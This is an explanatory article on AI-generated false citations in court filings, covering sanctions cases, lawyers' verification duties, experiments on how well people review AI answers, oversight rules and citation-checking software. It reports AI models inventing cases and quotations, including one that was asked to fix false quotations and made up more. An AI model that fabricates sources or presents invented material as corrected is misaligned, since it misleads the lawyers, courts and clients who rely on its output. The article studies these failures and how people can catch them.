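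The firm's AI policy may have made matters worse. Until 12 March 2025, it prohibited lawyers from using AI without approval. The next version, in force when the firm filed the motion five days later, required them to review any output meticulously. Mason told the court that because the firm banned AI, he had no reason to suspect that a cited case might not exist. He assumed that everyone had followed the rule, but Malaty had been using ChatGPT on the case since January.

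Cushing partly accepted Mason's argument that nobody could expect him to read every case, but held that a reasonable inquiry must at least include reading a newly discovered, favorable case on the central dispute of the trial. This is a sensible minimum for any senior reviewer, because a surprising source that solves the main problem deserves the most suspicion. The citation was also visibly flawed, since the motion attributed *Mack* to the Supreme Court but cited the reports of the Illinois Appellate Court.

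At a hearing in July, 58 days after the plaintiffs had exposed *Mack* as invented, Mason told Cushing three times that the problem was limited to one case. The plaintiffs then identified 14 places where the motion misdescribed the cases it cited. For example, it claimed that the court in *Barry v. Owens-Corning* had reduced a jury's award because it was excessive, when the court had refused to reduce it. Two earlier filings contained more errors, including a second invented case. Goldberg Segalla attributed only the two invented cases to AI and did not explain the other errors, so lawyers may have made some of them without AI.

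Checking only that cited cases exist is not enough. A reviewer who did this for ten of the 58 cases, picked at random, would have had about a 17% chance of finding *Mack*. If the 14 misdescriptions concerned 14 different cases, a reviewer who read the ten cases would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one misdescription.

In December 2025, Cushing ordered Mason to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $10,000 and the firm to pay them $49,500. The total matches the 59.5 hours that their lead lawyer spent uncovering the errors, at $1,000 an hour. Cushing also struck out the sections of the motion that challenged the ruling on other lead sources and the size of the award, so the client lost two of its arguments. Malaty, whom the firm had already fired, paid nothing because the Illinois rule applies to the person who signs.

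Cushing considered the original errors less serious than what happened after the plaintiffs discovered *Mack*. Once a reviewer finds one invented source in a colleague's work, the rest needs a fresh check, and the firm had eight weeks to do one.

### A corrected brief that nobody read

In the Louisiana case, W. Paul Wilkins represented a man who was suing the home improvement chain Lowe's over an injury. He had Claude write a brief asking the court to keep certain evidence out of the trial. A law clerk in his office reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. Wilkins showed Claude the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it. Claude had made up more material, according to Judge Jerry Edwards, whose words gave The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) its title.

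Edwards found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Wilkins had replaced the draft after the clerk reviewed it, and nobody reviewed the replacement, so the clerk had not missed the errors.

A model that is told a quotation is false can only write another plausible sentence unless it has the text of the decision to copy from. A person could have fixed the clerk's list by deleting each false quotation or copying the right words from the decision. A firm that uses a model for corrections has to treat the result as a new draft, because the model may also alter passages that the first reviewer had already approved. Software that compares the two versions can shorten the second review by showing which sentences have changed.

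In May 2026, Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. He gave Wilkins credit for his candor but noted that Wilkins knew the risk after the clerk's warning. Wilkins promised that a person with a law degree would check every citation and quotation as the last step before filing, which is the right time because nothing can change between the check and the filing.

Lowe's had asked the court to extend the inquiry to Wilkins's whole firm, which it accused of an "unchecked habit of misstating law" (Mealey's, *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026)). Wilkins asked the judge to disregard this. As Wilkins's opponent, Lowe's had an interest in the outcome, so its accusation is weak evidence of a wider problem.

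Despite the false quotations, Judge Edwards (2026) had granted the motion by Wilkins's client in part on 7 April, in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*. An argument can be right even when the sources cited for it are false, but the judge then has to find the real law himself.

The National Law Review describes an Alabama bankruptcy case in which a lawyer at one of the largest US firms lost a motion after the court found that her sources did not support it. Her request for reconsideration contained even more invented citations. Her firm paid more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

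### What lawyers have to check

Lawyers' duty to verify their citations is older than AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. Both Failla and Edwards applied this rule.

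The Sixth Circuit has stated the duty even more strictly. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, the court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements, and ruled that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified.

The American Bar Association, the main US professional body for lawyers, issued its first formal ethics opinion on AI, Formal Opinion 512, in 2024. In a passage that Cushing quotes, the opinion requires lawyers to review a model's analysis and citations before submitting them to a court. They must correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments, and any failure to include controlling authority, meaning decisions the court has to follow. The association's opinions are advisory, but an Illinois appeals court has cited this one with approval.

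The opinion goes further than the rule in *Park*. A lawyer could read every case in a brief and still miss one that the model left out. The table lists the checks separately, starting with the easiest.

| Question | What the reviewer has to do | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the full citation, not just the name | *Mack v. Anderson* |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text of the decision | The seven quotations in the Louisiana brief |
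| Does the source support the claim? | Read the decision | *Barry v. Owens-Corning*, cited for the opposite of its result |
| Is it still good law? | Check how later courts have treated it | The overruled *Casey* test in the Stanford study |
| Is an important source missing? | Research the question independently | A brief on abortion law that never mentions *Dobbs* |

A clerk without legal training could do the first two checks. The last three require legal knowledge, and the fifth also requires repeating some of the research that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

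Courts have been less clear about whether the person who signs must also read the sources. Cushing allowed some delegation but held the signer responsible for the result, and he recommended that the lawyer who did or actively supervised the work should sign. A federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000. One had used ChatGPT, and the other three had signed without checking. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock penalised lawyers on both sides of a case, ordering four of them to pay a total of $8,000, and warned against "serving as a rubberstamp". The safest reading of these rulings is that a firm can divide the work but must be able to name who read each source.

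In 2026, one US state began requiring court filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Such a statement could prompt a busy lawyer to ask who did the checking. But Mason's signature already certified a reasonable inquiry, and an assistant could add the new statement to the template as easily as the existing certification.

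Penalties don't reliably reflect how bad the errors were, because judges also weigh honesty and repetition. Wilkins admitted his mistake and paid $1,000. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief written largely by AI and for not being forthcoming about it. In another case, Malaty had to pay only $10 for about a dozen invalid citations, although she also agreed to cover the other side's fees.

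Lawyers also cannot assume that the court will catch errors they miss. Straight Arrow News reports that two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, issued rulings with errors in 2025 after nobody had verified AI output.

### What Charlotin's database can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in filings. The list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill (2026). That is about three times the 712 cases that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported for the end of 2025.

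This growth does not show that AI-assisted filings have become less reliable. Suppose lawyers and litigants submit 10,000 of these filings one year and 50,000 the next, and the share in which courts find false citations falls from 2% to 1%. The database would gain 200 cases in the first year and 500 in the second, even though the average filing had improved. Nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting false citations, and more people now know where to report them.

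Charlotin has been open about these limits. According to an early description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the list does not cover all false citations or all uses of AI in court. It also depends partly on submissions from the public. In some cases, AI use is inferred. His database entry for a British immigration case, for example, records one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones but gives the AI tool only as "Implied". Charlotin is developing a reference checker based on the database, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, though anyone can look up the decisions he lists.

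The Straits Times reports that the data show specialised legal tools to be more reliable than general chatbots, because most of the filings involved products such as ChatGPT. The data cannot establish this, since far more people may use ChatGPT, and those who pay for legal software may be more likely to have colleagues who check its output.

The database is more useful for showing what kinds of errors reach the courts. LawDistrict analysed 3,609 of these errors, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). About 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A reviewer who checked only whether each case existed could miss close to half of the errors. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because an invented case is easier for a judge or an opponent to notice.

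In 60% of the US cases, people representing themselves made the filings, and they usually have no colleague to review their work. Most entries are therefore not failures of professional review. Successful reviews do not appear. If Wilkins had deleted the quotations his clerk found, the clerk's work would have left no public record.

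## Experiments on people checking AI answers

Court decisions mostly record reviews that failed. To measure how often review works, researchers need to know where the errors are, or at least compare people who had an assistant with people who did not. They have run such experiments with law students and with caseworkers who help people claim public benefits. The caseworker trial comes closest to a direct test of human review, because the researchers chose which answers would be wrong.

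### Law students with two AI tools and with none

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave law students six assignments typical of junior lawyers' work, including analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. The students worked with one of two AI tools or with none. One tool, Vincent AI from the legal research company vLex, uses retrieval. The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, is a 2024 reasoning model that works through a problem before answering but had no legal database. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students took part, and each did two assignments under each condition. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the results do not depend on which students liked using AI.

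The table gives the results from the first version of the study, released in March 2025, as reported in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall quality, in four of six assignments | 8% to 15% | about 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 |

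The students' work without AI contained four hallucinations, according to vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the study.

The improvement in quality came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. Only o1-preview improved accuracy, and only when the students analysed a single document they had been given. A supervisor may take typos and muddled paragraphs as signs that a junior colleague rushed the work, but AI removes those signs and may leave the legal mistakes in place.

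vLex's press release claims that Vincent AI hallucinates "even less than human researchers". The difference is three hallucinations against four. If every student finished every assignment, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so both figures are between 1% and 2% of assignments. The researchers' own summary of the first version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes the two amounts as roughly the same, which is the better reading.

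The 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview are more worrying, but the numbers are still small, and work done without AI contained 4. If the two conditions were equally prone to hallucinations and each hallucination occurred independently, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 12% of the time. So the trial suggests that a model without a legal database adds false statements to finished work, but does not prove it.

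These counts cover only what the students handed in, so they also do not show how many of the tools' false statements the students removed, which is the number most relevant to review. Vincent AI's low count could mean that the tool made few errors, that its links to sources helped students find them, or both.

In an earlier trial on similar work, GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Newer models have improved on that, but both trials used students. Practising lawyers know more law and have more to lose from a false citation. They may also have less time for each document than the students had.

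### Caseworkers given right and wrong answers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a US programme that helps low-income households buy food. The caseworkers advise clients but do not decide who qualifies. The researchers chose them partly because a trained caseworker can stop a chatbot's false answer before it reaches the client.

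Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules in California. The researchers based the questions on government records of common errors, and two experts confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment when reporting income. Only clients who are elderly or legally disabled can, so the answer, as in much legal guidance, depends on a fact about the person that is easy to overlook.

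A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, with a correct and an incorrect version for the relevant questions, and chose which version each caseworker saw. They could therefore set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%, and the results do not depend on how good any particular model was in 2025.

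| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often didn't know the answers. But caseworkers' scores rose little more once the chatbot was over about 80% accurate. Those who saw nearly perfect suggestions scored 76%, though they could have scored at least 96% by copying them.

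Gosciak and colleagues examined the effect of wrong suggestions using 35 questions that at least some participants had seen with a wrong suggestion. The first three columns of figures show the share of caseworkers who chose the right answer, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs in order to help |
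|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 30% | 75% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 22% | 54% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 13% | 22% | 68% | 17% |
| All 35 | 19% | 38% | 73% | 36% |

On easy questions, three quarters of the caseworkers without a chatbot answered correctly, compared with fewer than a third of those who saw a wrong chatbot suggestion. This gap is hard to explain except as automation bias, since most of the people who saw a wrong suggestion would probably have known the answer without the chatbot.

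The last column shows how accurate a chatbot must be before seeing its suggestions is better than working alone. If the chatbot is right with probability a, the expected score is

a × (score with a right suggestion) + (1 − a) × (score with a wrong suggestion)

and the chatbot helps when this exceeds the score with no suggestion. On hard questions, a chatbot that is right one time in five is enough, because the caseworkers had little knowledge for it to displace. On easy ones it has to be right more than four times in five. Nava, the company that had built a real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, had a product that was 85% accurate on the questions in the study. At that accuracy on every type of question, it would raise scores by about 37 points on hard questions and two points on easy ones.

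A compliance officer who already knows most of the rules will find most questions easy, so an assistant must be much more accurate to help them than to help a newcomer. A firm that tests an assistant on its trainees could therefore overestimate how much it will help senior staff.

The contrast between easy and hard questions is probably somewhat exaggerated. Gosciak and colleagues sorted most questions by difficulty after the experiment, using the control group's answers. Some questions will have counted as easy because the few people who answered them were lucky, which makes the drop after a wrong suggestion look larger. Only four questions were in the easy group, so its percentages are rough. The drop across all 35 questions, from 38% to 19%, does not depend on how the questions were sorted.

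### When review removes right answers

Suppose a firm's only safeguard is a reviewer who performs as the caseworkers did on the 35 questions. In the earlier example, the assistant gives 1,000 answers a month, 100 of them wrong. After review, about 19 of the 100 wrong answers would be right, and about 244 of the 900 right answers would be wrong. The firm would have about 675 correct answers, compared with 900 without review.

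The trial differed from review at a firm in several ways. Nobody's benefits depended on the result, and about 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, though the results were similar without them. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside tools, so they judged the suggestions from memory, whereas a reviewer who doubted an answer at work could look up the rule. The trial therefore tested reading an answer and deciding whether it sounds right, without opening the source. Much workplace review is done the same way, as when a partner went through the *Mack v. Anderson* motion for "typos, accuracy of fact".

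A score of 19% also understates how often people rejected a wrong suggestion. Each question had four or five options, so someone could distrust the chatbot and then pick another wrong answer. A client would get bad advice either way, but the difference matters when designing a review process, because a reviewer who only has to flag a doubtful answer and pass it on may do better than one who has to correct it without help.

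Gosciak and colleagues call the caseworkers' lag behind very accurate chatbots an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. That is part of the explanation, but more trust would not have solved the problem, because the caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. They would have accepted more suggestions, both correct and false. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots or change over the 45 questions.

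Nobody told the caseworkers during the test which suggestions had been wrong, so they had little chance to learn. They may not learn much faster in real work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. If 15% of the answers were wrong, a typical user would have seen about two errors during the pilot and might not have noticed either.

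The same report estimates from the controlled trial that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. This appears to be a relative gain, such as from 49% to 69% of questions answered correctly, not 40 percentage points. The pilot mainly produced evidence about how much caseworkers used the chatbot and what they thought of it.

Caseworkers are a reasonable stand-in for compliance staff, since both apply detailed rules to other people's circumstances. Experiments on taxpayers are less useful here because they test clients who receive advice, not accountants who review AI output before it reaches a client. Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, for example, studies how much people who prepare their own returns rely on AI compared with certified public accountants.

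### A hundred experiments from other fields

The caseworkers did better with a good chatbot than without one, but worse than the chatbot would have done alone. The same has happened in many other kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

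Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the size of the gap as a Hedges' g of −0.23. This statistic puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) ÷ typical spread of scores

with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. If individual scores typically vary by ten points around the average, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower. Researchers usually regard an effect of this size as small.

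Martech Zone then wrongly summarises the finding as combinations doing worse than "either working alone". The comparison is with the better of the two. In the caseworker trial, that was the near-perfect chatbot, so the combination's 76% would count as a loss in this analysis, although it was 27 points above what the caseworkers managed by themselves. The right comparison depends on the decision. A charity deciding whether to give its staff a chatbot should compare staff who have it with staff who do not. A firm that already has an assistant and wants to know whether review is worth paying for should compare reviewed answers with the assistant's unreviewed ones.

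MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decision-making tasks and showed more promise on creative ones. Accepting or rejecting an assistant's answer is a decision, so the less favorable results apply to it more directly. Drafting a letter with an assistant's help is closer to a creative task, and the law students' letters did improve.

Combinations of people and AI were also more likely to succeed on tasks that people alone did better than AI alone. This is plausible because someone who is more accurate than the assistant has a better basis for overruling it. Before relying on review, firms can test reviewers on a set of questions, giving them the source documents but not the assistant. If the reviewers score lower than the assistant, their corrections may well introduce more errors than they remove.

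All this evidence comes from other fields and mostly from older technology. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced by The Living Library. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so few of the experiments can have involved assistants that write long answers with citations. A reviewer has little to check a label or score against, but can follow a link in a legal answer to check whether the answer is true.

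### The arithmetic of one reviewer and two

Even a good reviewer leaves more errors than one might expect. Suppose a brief has 60 citations, as many as the one in *Flycatcher*, and each has a 5% chance of being faulty. On average, three are. A reviewer catches 80% of faulty citations, which is far better than the caseworkers did with wrong suggestions. Each citation then has a 5% × 20% = 1% chance of being faulty and getting through, and the chance that at least one does is

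1 − (1 − 0.01)⁶⁰ = 45%

If a second reviewer also catches 80% of faults, and their misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the chance that any given citation is faulty and gets past both falls to 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2%. The chance that at least one fault survives falls to 11%.

That figure assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, but colleagues rarely do, because they find the same errors difficult. Suppose half of the faulty citations are invented cases, which both reviewers always catch, and half are real cases that the brief misdescribes, which each reviewer catches 60% of the time. Each reviewer still catches 80% overall. But the first reviewer misses only misdescribed cases, and the second misses 40% of those, so the chance of a surviving fault is 21%.

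Trusting the first check can do as much harm. A second reviewer who knows that a careful colleague has approved the brief may open only half of the sources, and would then catch about 40% of the remaining errors instead of 80%.

| Review of 60 citations, 5% of them faulty | Chance that at least one fault survives |
|---|---|
| No review | 95% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 45% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated misses | 11% |
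| Two reviewers who both struggle with misdescribed cases | 21% |
| Two reviewers, the second opening half of the sources | 30% |
| One reviewer who catches 95% | 14% |

The last row suggests that one thorough reviewer catches almost as many errors as two independent reviewers who each catch 80%, and more than two who rely on each other. A firm with ten hours for checking may do better to give them all to one person, with instructions to open every source. If it uses two people, it should hide the first one's marks from the second until both have finished. It could also have one person confirm quotations and the other read the decisions, so that they miss different errors.

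The assistant can also share reviewers' first-round habits. If the assistant misreads an ambiguous exception because most people misread it, a reviewer is more likely than usual to make the same mistake. The calculation above treats every fault as equally easy to catch, so it will be too optimistic when the assistant makes errors that a person would also make.

The 5% and the 80% are assumptions that organisations can replace with their own figures. To estimate their own version of the 80% catch rate, they need to plant known errors in the answers that reviewers check. If a reviewer found 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, because finding invented cases doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice real cases that are misdescribed. Somebody also has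 to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the answers.

### What helps a reviewer

Expertise helps less reliably than most review policies assume. In the caseworker trial, years of experience and familiarity with the material were only weakly linked to accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about tasks that people do better than AI is stronger evidence for expertise. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from skill at the particular question rather than from seniority. An experienced employment lawyer, for example, may be a poor reviewer of an answer about pension regulation.

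None of the trials described here varied how much time reviewers had, so the evidence on the effect of time is indirect. Caseworkers who saw suggestions took a median of about 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 for those who saw none, even though the first group also had to read and judge the suggestions. At that pace, a person would get through 60 citations in 37 minutes, while looking them all up would take about five hours.

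A University of Minnesota trial offers some evidence on time and the order of work. About 100 law students first wrote a memo on an unfamiliar area of property law, half of them using Gemini 2.5 Pro and half working without AI. All of them then wrote a second memo without AI, applying what they had learned to a client's problem, and had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes these steps.

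Students who used AI for the first memo improved their work by 50% to 70% compared with the others, and also wrote better second memos after losing access to it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had expected early use of AI to weaken students' understanding, but it did not, probably because the AI gave students a better summary of the rules to work from. A reviewer who started from a wrong summary would presumably carry the error forward just as easily.

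The revision step is closer to review, because each student had reached a view of the problem before seeing the AI's suggestions. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, so forming a view first did not reliably protect good work from bad changes. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when tired or under artificially tight deadlines.

That result needs some caution because every student revised with AI, leaving no comparison group. A very high score usually reflects some luck or a generous grader, so the memo's next version will tend to score lower whatever the student does. Rushing could also explain some of the decline. The trial gives reason to suspect that AI revisions pull strong work towards the average, and a group that revised without AI for the same 20 minutes would help to test this.

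The caseworker figures give a better reason to have reviewers answer first. On easy questions, 75% of caseworkers without suggestions were right. If caseworkers had written down their answers before seeing a wrong suggestion, about three quarters of them would have had a correct answer that conflicted with it, which could have prompted them to check the rulebook. Answering first would help much less on hard questions, where only 22% would have had the right answer, and it would lose most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. A firm could reserve it for questions where an error would be serious, such as whether a breach is reportable. The trial did not test whether people would stand by their first answer, since no participant gave one before seeing a suggestion.

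The case for showing sources is the strongest, because reviewers can check an answer against them instead of relying on judgment. Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word quotations from policy documents, and are studying whether these make caseworkers more accurate. They are more doubtful about warnings, which have had limited effects in earlier research and may put people off correct answers. Confidence scores may not improve accuracy if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

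Even with links to the source, a reviewer can have a lot to read. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for checking such summaries. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the nine transcripts loaded into the prototype average about 3,760 lines each. To check a summary, a lawyer has to find the lines that support each sentence and notice anything important that the summary leaves out.

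In the prototype, a language model first extracts short statements of fact, called "nuggets", from the transcript, along with their page and line numbers. The model then compares the summary with this list and marks each nugget as fully present, partly present or missing. It also rates every citation in the summary for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. The lawyer sees the doubtful passages highlighted and can click through to the testimony. A second mode places two summaries side by side and colours the facts they share and those that appear in only one.

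In the paper's example, a summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the witness had mentioned the amount and not life insurance. The software rates the citation as accurate and covered but insufficient. A hurried lawyer who saw two good ratings out of three might leave the sentence unchanged, although the detail missing from the testimony could determine what the money was for.

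The list of missing facts is the more original feature, because it gives reviewers a way to spot omissions. But a model also compiles this list, so a fact that it failed to extract from the transcript will not appear as missing. The summaries and the ratings both come from Claude models, which might overlook the same things.

Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the design but do not test it on users, so their work is not yet evidence that such aids reduce errors. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text led legal experts to trust summaries more and edit them faster. Those results do not show that the experts caught more mistakes, and greater trust and faster editing could also mean they caught fewer.

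An assistant can also help by withholding answers it is likely to get wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. The evidence here comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), participants judged clinical cases and saw either all of an AI model's predictions or only those the system did not withhold. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it also increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present. If the same happened in compliance work, staff might take a withheld answer to mean that no rule applies, so an assistant that withholds an answer should state that a rule may still apply.

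### Rules that require human oversight

Many laws and policies deal with the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they rely on an untested assumption that people can oversee these systems effectively. Evidence from other research suggests that people often can't. He also argues that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty system by saying that a person will check it, and the agency and its vendor can avoid responsibility when that check fails.

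Green wrote about algorithms used by governments, before ChatGPT existed, but the caseworker trial supports his first point. Trained people corrected fewer than one in five of the wrong answers they read from a chatbot. A rule that only required a caseworker to approve each answer would have provided little protection, despite appearing to protect people.

The case for review is stronger when the reviewer has something to check the answer against. Another defendant's lawyer in *Flycatcher* and the law clerk in Louisiana both caught invented material by comparing a brief with outside records. Although people seem poor at noticing that a fluent answer is false, they seem fairly good at finding that a case isn't where the citation says it is. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to rules that ask for a person's approval without specifying what that person must open, read or recalculate.

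He proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. Private firms have no equivalent of public approval, but they can produce the evidence with the planted-error test described above.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the kind of oversight that Green questions, and describes it in more detail than many policies do. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This last requirement is modest, since a reviewer can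 be aware of the bias and still not know which answers are wrong.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters for the reasons in the table above, because a second reviewer who relies on the first adds little.

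These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Even then, Article 14 will apply to few of the assistants discussed here. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that help courts research and interpret the law, systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that tells a compliance officer about the 72-hour deadline, or finds a page in a property insurer's rating manual, would ordinarily fall outside the list. A chatbot like Nava's would ordinarily fall outside it too if a European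 charity used it only to advise applicants, because the charity does not decide their claims.

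## Software that checks citations for the reviewer

People are fairly good at looking up a case and searching a decision for a quotation, and these checks are also the easiest to automate. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how much of a reviewer's work software can take over. They first measured whether newer models invent fewer citations, then built a checker and planted errors for it to find.

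### False citations from eight ChatGPT models

The researchers collected court filings that contained AI-generated false citations and wrote 92 prompts to produce similar documents. One prompt asks for an objection to a recommendation that a plaintiff pay her own court fees, and lists facts about her income and household. They gave the prompts to eight models from late 2023 to late 2025, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a nonprofit's free database.

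A citation counted as false if no such case existed or if its name and its reference belonged to different cases. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The reference means page 348 in volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Chance alone would rarely produce an increase this large (p = 0.001). GPT-5.1 was still far more reliable than GPT-3.5, so the results suggest that progress stalled, not that models are returning to their old error rates.

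The measure does not count invented quotations or real cases cited for claims they do not support. The true share of faulty citations is therefore higher and may have followed a different trend. The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so ordinary drafting may produce fewer false citations. The experiment does not cover models released after GPT-5.1, the stronger models that ChatGPT's paying users could choose, or legal products that search a case database.

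Models do much worse when they have to recall a specific citation. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to retrieve or complete citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty prevented some confident inventions but did not produce more correct citations. In the Princeton experiment, the models could choose which cases to cite, so they could stay with ones they reproduced reliably.

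Newer drafts contain more citations, so they would take longer to check even if the error rate had stayed the same. They would also be more likely to contain at least one false citation.

The cited cases have also become less familiar. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations each, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. An experienced lawyer may know a landmark case from memory but has to look up an obscure one, which a free database is more likely to lack. But obscurity probably does not explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and had the lowest error rate.

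Lawyers may also have to check their opponents' citations. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* describes a New York appeals judge who criticised a lawyer for not telling the court that the other side's brief cited fictitious cases. In a 2025 California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court refused to award sanctions money to opposing lawyers who had not reported invented citations.

### Five types of error

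The researchers based their error types on real court filings. The table gives an example of each from the errors they planted.

| Type of error | Original | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Mismatched name | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 |
| Misquote | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" |
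| Misrepresentation | "These rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge | "Any private policies" cannot support one under Kansas law |

A database lookup can expose the first two types. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about an earlier draft, points out that detecting the other three requires the text of the decision. The list does not include overruled cases or important cases that a brief fails to mention. A checker could get a perfect score on this test and still approve a brief that relied on the overruled *Casey* standard.

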